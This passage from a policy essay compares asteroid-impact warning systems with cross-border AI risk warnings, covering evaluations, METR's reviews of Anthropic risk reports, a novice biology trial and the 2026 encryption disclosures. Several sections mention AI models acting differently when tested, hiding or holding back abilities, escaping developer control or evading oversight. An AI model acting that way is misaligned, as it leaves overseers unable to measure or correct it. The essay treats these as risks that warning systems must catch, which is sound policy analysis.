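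She said Britain and China can agree on hotlines, incident reporting, testing and the principle that humans must stay in control, even if they don't agree on everything. She described China as a challenge to Britain's security, but favored talks because Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models, which spread across borders and which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

If an AI agent accidentally damaged another country's power grid, that country might mistake the accident for an attack, much as some people in Chelyabinsk mistook an asteroid for a nuclear strike. A hotline call within the hour could prevent that dangerous mistake and do more good than a formal report two weeks later.

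Besides a hotline, officials need to know what would justify a call, who may make it and what they may reveal. According to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026), Metreweli announced neither an agreement nor a timetable. A line between London and Beijing would leave out the United States, where much of the danger could originate. A line between Washington and Beijing would connect the two governments most likely to have something to report, but every other country would still depend on them to pass the news on.

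Metreweli also asked AI developers for measures that could produce warnings sooner than diplomacy will. She wants independent evaluators to test the most advanced models before release, and developers to give defenders access first when a model has serious offensive abilities. A hospital network or power company that can use such a model before attackers do has time to find and fix its own weaknesses. She expects this to matter soon and has warned that flaws found by AI will cause a period of broad cyber disruption (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

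### What 24 countries have in place

Qiao and colleagues' assessment of 24 countries is the best overview of national preparations. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for sharing risk notices and case information across borders and for holding joint exercises.

The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions and grouped the answers into 22 indicators. Laws and institutions counted if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions counted if they took place between January 2024 and that date. An arrangement had to mention AI explicitly, so a general cybersecurity agreement did not count. The researchers gave each country one of five grades on each indicator and treated the top two grades as "relatively stable".

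The cross-border indicator rests on four facts:

1. whether the country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network
2. whether the country has an agreement with another country to share information about AI risks
3. whether it has issued AI warnings or guidance jointly with foreign institutions
4. whether it has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario

A country needed the exercise plus either the agreement or the joint guidance to reach the second-highest grade. It could therefore pass by attending one exercise and co-signing one guidance document, without promising to warn anyone. A country that had signed an agreement and issued several joint warnings would still fail if it hadn't taken part in an exercise. The figure is a reasonable measure of how much countries practice working together, but a poor measure of how many have a duty to notify.

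The figure may understate the true level of cooperation. Qiao and colleagues caution that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists, and allies may well exchange warnings about AI through intelligence channels that leave no public record. The assessment also excludes military uses of AI, and it ended before the Paris Call. Its contributors include staff of AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, although outsiders can check the grades against the published criteria.

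On the other indicators, about two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks in general. Fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing that might reveal a dangerous ability in a particular model, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. More than half took an active part in international AI bodies. So many governments already meet to discuss AI but have no routine way to tell one another about a specific danger.

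### What is missing compared with IAWN and SMPAG

AI governance is ahead of planetary defense in its power to require reports. IAWN cannot make an observatory report anything, but California can already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will soon be able to fine those that don't. Required reporting is also more necessary for AI, because a company may be the only one able to see a problem in its model.

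These duties end once a report reaches the regulator. UNOOSA forwarded IAWN's warning about 2024 YR4 to 193 member states the day after receiving it, but no office has that job for AI. The gap is especially awkward in the United States because, without a comprehensive federal AI law, developers send their mandatory reports to state governments, which don't normally conduct foreign policy. A warning sent to California would probably have to go through the federal government before it could reach other countries.

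Countries sharing warnings would need a common format for incident reports. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, proposed one that each country could adapt to its own rules. Qiao and colleagues suggest adding specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding. States could take these modest steps without settling their larger disagreements about AI.

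Agreeing on when to send a message will be harder. AI developers set their own capability thresholds, and incident laws differ in what they cover, so AI has no common threshold like IAWN's 1 percent. People still disagree about whether AI's abilities can be measured well enough to support one.

Nobody is responsible for ending an AI alert either. IAWN's all-clear for 2024 YR4 went to every government that had received the alarm. If a government warned others about a model and the developer then fixed the problem, some recipients might keep restricting a safe product. For an open-weight model, an all-clear might never be justified, because people could continue using the dangerous version.

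AI has no counterpart to SMPAG, where the agencies that would have to act in a crisis work out their options together beforehand. Few countries have rehearsed an AI emergency with others. Public health offers a more accessible precedent than asteroid defense. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a multinational exercise that tested how information, staff and decisions would move between countries during a major outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could start with a fictional incident report to one regulator and measure how long the report takes to reach the other governments that need it.

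## Can AI danger be measured well enough for agreed thresholds?

Evaluators can't yet measure AI danger well enough for states to agree on a single number, as they did with a 1 percent chance of impact for asteroids. Tests can show that a model has gained an ability or outperforms the previous one, but they are much worse at showing how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. States could still use tests to agree on a threshold at which developers must report, if it is well below the level of ability that would justify drastic action.

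### How the two measurements differ

| Property | Asteroid | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Positions in the sky | Test scores, and the work of people using the model |
| Link from the data to the harm | The laws of motion | Experts' judgment of what the results imply |
| Form of the result | A probability of impact on a given date | A judgment that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold |
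| Effect of more data | Moves the probability toward 0 or 100 percent | May leave experts still disagreeing |
| Stability of the hazard | The orbit changes little, and predictably | Abilities change with each release, new tools and better prompting |
| Check against real outcomes | Later observations and small impacts | Very few |

AI evaluation is weakest at linking data to harm. Astronomers can use known physical laws to calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from its orbit. No comparable law predicts how many people could make a virus with help from an AI model that scores well on a virology exam, so someone has to judge how much of the real work the exam leaves out.

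The same model weights can also do more with better instructions, with software tools, or when several copies work together. Safeguards and access can differ too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools, safeguards and users. It can also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic released version 5.2 ten weeks after publishing the safety results for version 5.1.

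Some tests stop being informative because models become too good at them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research, which can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discuss. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

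### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, an AI model's test score can be a poor guide to its real-world effect. Models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone and without written procedures. The five tasks together modeled the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

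The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The rest of the data look somewhat worse for safety. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

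Suppose that states had agreed to issue a warning when a model doubles a novice's chance of success. The range includes no effect and a doubling, so this trial could not have told them whether the models had crossed the line. A larger trial would help, but it would have to be much larger. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the standard approximation for the size of each group is:

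6.18 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 250 people

That makes about 500 people in total, more than three times as many as took part.

Measurements also go out of date. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about late-2026 ones. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. His statement doesn't contradict the earlier trial, since he may have been describing later models or more skilled users.

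### Anthropic's judgment on new biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous version.

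In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on two demanding scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.

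No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that were barely relevant to the problem.

The estimate of time saved rose by almost 80 percent from one model to the next, while the plans remained mostly unworkable. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to the weaknesses. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many such documents, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. He describes the process as collecting data and then going by "vibes", although he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that these tests would predict the resulting jump in capability.

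Outsiders can't check this judgment as they can check whether an asteroid meets the 1 percent threshold. Anthropic could make it easier to check by stating beforehand which combination of feasibility scores and time saved would count as CB-2. But a developer could then adjust its tests or its model to stay just below the published threshold. Independent evaluators could reduce that problem by keeping the test questions secret and publishing only the threshold.

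### What METR's reviews found

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published several assessments of Anthropic's models and risk reports in 2026. They show that experts can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether anyone has demonstrated that it is low.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR concluded that the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

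The October review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

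That last doubt is the most serious for a warning system. If Anthropic's methods would rate both a safe model and a moderately dangerous one "low", governments learn very little from the rating. The reviewers were reassured by the model's limited abilities, but that part of the case is the most likely to weaken with new releases.

In November METR published a review of the risk from automated AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but says those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated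 the threshold as crossed.

More data might not have settled this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't easily help because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The asteroid centers could resolve their disagreement about 2024 YR4 more easily because they were estimating the same well-defined quantity.

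Anthropic's August report also lists changes to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Governments can't easily compare one report with the next if the developer can change the definitions in between, even if it has good reasons to reword a vague threshold. IAWN and SMPAG, by contrast, appear to have kept the same numerical thresholds since 2017.

### How a good test can raise mostly false alarms

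Even an accurate test can raise mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 20 are over a danger line, and the test is right 90 percent of the time for models on either side of the line. It would correctly flag 18 dangerous models and wrongly flag 98 others.

- Dangerous models that the test flags: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- Safe models that it flags by mistake: 980 × 0.1 = 98
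- Share of alerts that are correct: 18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5 percent

About 85 percent of the alerts are wrong, and the test also misses two dangerous models.

A second test of the same quality could help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. In that case, evaluators who issue an alert only when both tests flag a model will catch about 16 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 10 safe ones. About 62 percent of the alerts will be correct, but the evaluators will miss about four dangerous models instead of two. If both tests rely on the same flawed benchmark, they will produce the same errors, and the second will add nothing.

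The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20 percent of the models were over the threshold, about 69 percent of alerts from the first test alone would be correct. Alerts from an unchanged test may therefore become more reliable as AI advances and dangerous models become more common.

The asteroid system has an even higher rate of false alarms, about 99 in 100 at the threshold. Governments can tolerate this because the notice includes the odds, waiting for more data does little harm, and astronomers can usually determine within weeks or months whether the asteroid will hit. An alert about an AI model could remain unresolved for much longer while the developer lost sales or the public used a dangerous product.

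The 90 percent in the example is also invented. Nobody knows the real error rate of an AI evaluation for catastrophic abilities, because there is no set of models known to be above or below the threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

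### Why states have not kept their Seoul promise

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work toward shared thresholds for severe AI risks. This included identifying abilities that would make a model too dangerous without proper safeguards, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced no common thresholds, and states still had none in December 2026.

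To agree on thresholds, states would have to define a dangerous ability, choose tests for it and decide what result was too high. Even Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether one company's models had crossed one threshold. Some cases are also hard to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. It isn't clear whether that would count as a catastrophe in progress or a contained failure.

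Governments have found it easier to agree on thresholds for the computation used in training than for a model's abilities. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that testing for abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. They know in advance roughly how much computation they will use. A threshold of about 10²⁶ operations became a common reference point for extra scrutiny.

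Officials can measure training computation early and use it as a rough proxy for an AI model's ability, much as brightness is a rough proxy for an asteroid's size. But the relation between computation and ability changes as algorithms improve, while the relation between brightness and size stays the same. If developers can get the same ability from a third of the computation, a fixed limit becomes three times as permissive. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. A computation threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to test, but not to decide which ones are dangerous.

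Politics has also hindered agreement on thresholds. China did not join the Seoul promise, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general declaration in Paris. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) argues that export controls and zero-sum thinking make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Many of its contributors are Chinese, and the complaint matches China's objections to American limits on chip sales. The effect is plausible whoever is at fault, because a country that fears falling behind will hesitate to accept a threshold that might stop its own developers first. Mengesha argues that companies also tend to resist precise triggers, because vague commitments preserve their bargaining power.

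### What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty itself may discourage action. In these games, players choose how much of their own money to put into a common fund, and everyone suffers a loss if the fund falls short of a threshold. Mengesha reports that when players were unsure where the threshold lay or how bad the consequences would be, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

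An example, not taken from the experiments, shows why. Ten players must raise $100 together or lose $15 each. If the other nine have each given $10, the last player should give $10 too, because it saves her $15.

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between $50 and $150, with every amount equally likely. The last player's $10 lowers the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points. This is worth $1.50 to her on average:

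0.10 × $15 = $1.50

She does better by keeping the money. But her contribution would be worth $1.50 to each of the ten players, or $15 in total, so the group loses when she withholds it. If everyone reasons this way, the fund will stay empty.

Mengesha emphasizes the players' expectations of one another, because a player who doubts that others will contribute has less reason to contribute herself. AI developers and states may face both this problem and uncertainty about the threshold, since they don't know how capable AI can become before it is dangerous and can't see how their rivals would respond to a warning. But the players had no commercial or military advantage to gain from approaching the threshold, which suggests that cooperation on AI will be harder. The players also couldn't do research to find the threshold, as AI developers and states can, which suggests that better evaluations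 could make cooperation easier.

An agreed reporting threshold could help even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, but states can choose a definite point at which everyone must share information. The 1 percent threshold for asteroids has no published calculation behind it either. Mengesha proposes that developers, governments and infrastructure operators also file their planned responses in a shared registry, so that each can see what the others intend to do.

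### Asteroid practices that could help

AI could have graduated triggers, as the asteroid system does, and they need not all measure the same thing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends three grounds for a report within a government-led project:

- a fixed interval, such as every three months
- a set increase in effective compute, a measure of computation that also counts improvements in algorithms
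- any sign of an ability on an agreed list

The combination is useful because each trigger can catch something the others miss. A quarterly report would cover a model that had improved through better tools without further training. A compute trigger would prompt tests before anyone had seen a dangerous ability, and its spacing would determine how often those tests happened. In 2025 OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A sixteenfold increase would have triggered four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

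METR's November review illustrates why Hastings-Woodhouse wants a buffer between the threshold for reporting and the threshold for halting development. METR's evaluators could believe that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold without believing that the models posed a high risk. If crossing that threshold had automatically required a shutdown, the argument over an ambiguous measurement would have been much more bitter.

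States could base the size of the buffer on how much time they need to prepare. If they need four months and a developer releases a better model every ten weeks, the reporting line should be at least two releases below the danger line. A wider buffer will produce more reports about models that turn out to be harmless. This is acceptable if the reports go to a small group of specialists and don't require the developer to stop selling the model.

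Several independent assessors could then compare their results before anyone warns other governments, as the three asteroid centers do. The false-alarm example shows how much this can help, but only if the assessors make different mistakes. They should write their own test questions, try different ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and not rely entirely on the developer's summary. They should also have a deadline of perhaps two weeks. If they still disagree by then, they should send out the range of their views, because governments would want to know about a dispute over whether a model is dangerous.

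Astronomers use the Torino scale to inform the public and the Palermo scale to set their own priorities. AI developers mostly use one set of labels for both audiences. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A specialist would want to know which evidence had changed and how uncertain the company was, while a member of the public would mainly want to know whether to do anything. A technical scale could give ranges and list the abilities that evaluators could not rule out. A public scale could have a few levels and state plainly what people should do at each, with most levels requiring no action. Having two scales would let evaluators report small changes to one another without alarming the public, though it would not make the measurements more accurate.

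### Would the most dangerous systems give any warning?

A system of thresholds depends on danger growing gradually enough for someone to notice it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI's abilities may improve in sudden jumps, and that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe before its release if it escapes its developer's control during training or someone steals its weights. Anthropic's August report lists related limitations of its assessment: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. A model that could take control from humans might therefore pass every test until it was too late to respond.

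One reply is that this argument doesn't apply equally to every danger. In biology, tests have shown Anthropic's models becoming more helpful over several releases, and people still have to do the laboratory work. METR also found that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with earlier progress. A gradual trend can end without warning, but while it lasts, thresholds can give governments time to prepare.

Evaluators can also track conditions that make a jump more likely, such as the amount of computation going into a new model or how much AI is speeding up its developer's research. These signs don't depend on the model displaying a dangerous ability in a test, but they are less specific, and a model that can hide its abilities might also hold back in ordinary research.

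States could also require a report whenever tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. The developer would then have to provide better evidence or add safeguards, as several did in 2025 over biological misuse. When METR's hardest tasks failed to show the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, that result was definite and fairly objective, even though nobody could say how dangerous the model was. The rule would apply often, perhaps to every new frontier model, which is another reason for it to require only a report.

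Asteroid surveys are useful even though they have a blind spot near the Sun, the direction from which the Chelyabinsk asteroid arrived undetected in 2013. Dangerous AI poses a further problem because a developer may train a model, deliberately or not, in ways that make its dangerous behavior harder to detect, whereas asteroids don't change in response to being observed.

The objection is convincing against a policy that relies on warnings alone. Mengesha argues that institutions also need to be able to respond when prevention has failed and nobody understands exactly what went wrong. The objection is much less convincing as a reason to have no thresholds, since criminals could do terrible damage with an ordinary frontier model without any sudden jump in its abilities. The greater risk is that governments will take the absence of an alert as proof of safety, so every report that a model is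 below a threshold should state which abilities the tests could not rule out.

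## Would those who find a dangerous AI capability tell other states?

A company that finds a dangerous AI capability would probably tell its own government, which might tell a few allies. Other states could learn of it much later or not at all. Something similar happened in 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks show that states will accept a duty to report hazards they would rather hide, though they have not always honored it.

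### Reasons to stay silent

Astronomers lose nothing by reporting an asteroid, but an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability can lose sales, trade secrets or its lead over competitors. Most of the harm from silence would fall on other people. Suppose reporting a capability would delay a product and cost the company $200 million, while staying silent would carry a 2 percent chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. If the company would have to pay $2 billion of that, its expected loss from silence is $40 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, even though the total expected damage is $1 billion.

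- Expected cost of silence to the company: 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million
- Expected cost of silence to everyone: 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

The company is $160 million better off keeping quiet, although reporting would be much better for the world. If regulators uncovered half of all concealed findings, the fine would have to exceed $320 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. These costs are invented, and they leave out the company's reputation and its employees' consciences, which may do more than fines to make it report.

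Commercial pressure can also favor disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were trying to reassure investors and governments before going public. OpenAI nevertheless announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Because such an announcement also advertises the model, companies may be quicker to report an impressive ability than a failed safeguard or a theft of model weights, which would make them look careless.

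Governments have their own reasons to keep a dangerous AI capability secret. A new way to read other people's messages, for example, is useful to spies. A warning can also help a rival's researchers decide what to work on by showing them that something is possible. Asteroid warnings don't raise these concerns because they don't give anyone a weapon.

### How companies disclosed the encryption findings

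Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. A large enough quantum computer could break many current methods, so governments want to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in both old and new methods, and the companies involved disclosed them in very different ways.

| Finding | Systems at risk | Disclosure |
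|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | None in use | Published |
| Anthropic, 30 November | None immediately; the research concerned post-quantum methods | Published; outside cryptographers assessed it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, in "recent months" | Some encryption now in use | Private report to the US government |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers the July findings about a newer digital signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. The company could publish them with little risk because no working system depended on either.

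Outsiders could also check the November papers, which included a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical and thought it did not affect the encryption used today. This was similar to asteroid monitoring, where outside experts can examine the data behind a warning.

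In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found weaknesses in current encryption while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

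The more a finding threatened systems in use, the less outsiders learned about it. Security researchers have a good reason to withhold details, because a published weakness helps attackers until defenders can fix it. But it may mean that the most dangerous AI findings get the least checking, whereas a more dangerous asteroid gets more checking because it attracts more observers and more governments.

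### Who knew, and when

| Recipient | When it learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | During private talks that began in summer 2026 | Reports from the companies |
| Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company | By 3 December | A confidential briefing |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | By 3 December | Classified channels |
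| The public, and probably most governments | 2 December | The NSA's press release |

The talks stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the two US agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

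Britain learned of the encryption threat from its American partner. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. Even a close ally with its own experts therefore let Washington decide what the public should know.

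It isn't clear which other governments were warned privately. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) shows that by 3 December Germany's cybersecurity agency was recommending a fast switch to quantum-safe cryptography, but it could have been responding only to the public warning. China was almost certainly not warned privately, since VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared it would steal the work. Most states without a close intelligence relationship with Washington probably learned of it from the news.

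When the asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the warning threshold, US officials received formal notice about a day before the UN, and the data were public. With encryption, the US government's head start seems to have been about two months or more. That matters even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, as the NSA warned. A diplomat from an uninformed country who sent a sensitive message in October may have used an encryption method that the US government already had reason to doubt.

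There is a serious case for the delay. Nobody can replace the world's encryption in a week, so an early warning might have helped attackers more than defenders. The companies also had to work out what they had found before anyone could give sensible advice. These are good reasons to withhold the method, but much weaker reasons to tell one foreign cybersecurity agency and not another that protects just as many people.

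Governments can share a general warning more easily than a specific one. In June 2026, intelligence bodies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly urged leaders to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks that could come within months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that their statement did not refer to any company. This omission avoided embarrassing anyone, but it meant a hospital or ministry could not tell which model or system to worry about.

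### What the public warning left out

The NSA's press release and seven-page advisory did not describe the findings or name the companies or the affected algorithms, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). The advisory did give administrators detailed instructions to list every encryption algorithm their systems use, flag certain kinds and replace outdated certificates. IAWN's sample asteroid message has the opposite weakness, since it describes the hazard carefully but gives no advice about what to do.

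Readers had to guess what the notice left out. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and told followers to assume that two very common families of encryption were at risk (post reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Many people also couldn't tell whether the NSA's warning concerned the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. Whitehouse clarified this the next day, but one sentence in the original notice would have done so.

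The tone was confusing too. On the same day, the NSA described a "significant threat" and joined two other agencies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true of a weakness that will take years to exploit, but Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks soared. Anyone with advance notice could profit from price movements like these, which is another reason to keep a record of who receives such notice.

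People who had the details also chose very different schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier. The NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. The companies may be able to move faster than a whole country. Governments without the details can't tell whether 2030 is still safe, whereas an IAWN notice gives governments a probability and a date.

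### When the recipient is a code-breaking agency

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has an interest in both fixing a security weakness and keeping it secret. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding between the two, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh disclosure against intelligence use. Foreign governments do not take part. UNOOSA, which relays asteroid warnings, does not face this conflict because it has nothing to gain from keeping an asteroid secret.

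Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the NSA wants a first look at any significant code-breaking finding by AI companies. The agency is also considering whether to require US security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. Unnamed sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the companies' joint statement mentions restrictions and safeguards but no pause.

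OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources added that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. That would give them a good reason not to share discoveries with American companies.

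European experts also fear depending on American intelligence, according to UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico story. The NSA's conduct is partly reassuring, because the agency issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected and so gave up some of whatever advantage it had. It also has expertise that few civilian agencies can match. But other countries cannot know what it chose not to disclose, so a warning system that depends on their trust should send notices through an office that doesn't collect intelligence.

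### The duty to report a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked for an explanation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

A state must give notice if an accident under its control releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. It must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, which passes the information on to other states. The notice covers:

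- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility involved and the likely cause
- the type and amount of radioactive material
- weather conditions and radiation measurements
- protective measures and how the release will probably develop

The state sends updates until the emergency ends. It may provide some information in confidence, which limits how recipients can use it. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

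The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, and a government can dispute whether it applies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the material had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so a government could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

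Even so, the ruthenium revealed the release. Nobody in Sweden could detect what an AI model did during a private test in California, so an AI treaty would depend far more on honest reporting. The nuclear convention's threshold for reporting would also come too late for AI. A state doesn't have to report a design flaw in a reactor if no release is likely, and a similar AI rule would leave out dangerous abilities that developers find in testing. An AI treaty could much more easily copy the convention's list of what a report should contain and its use of a neutral agency to relay reports.

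### Four questions about an outbreak

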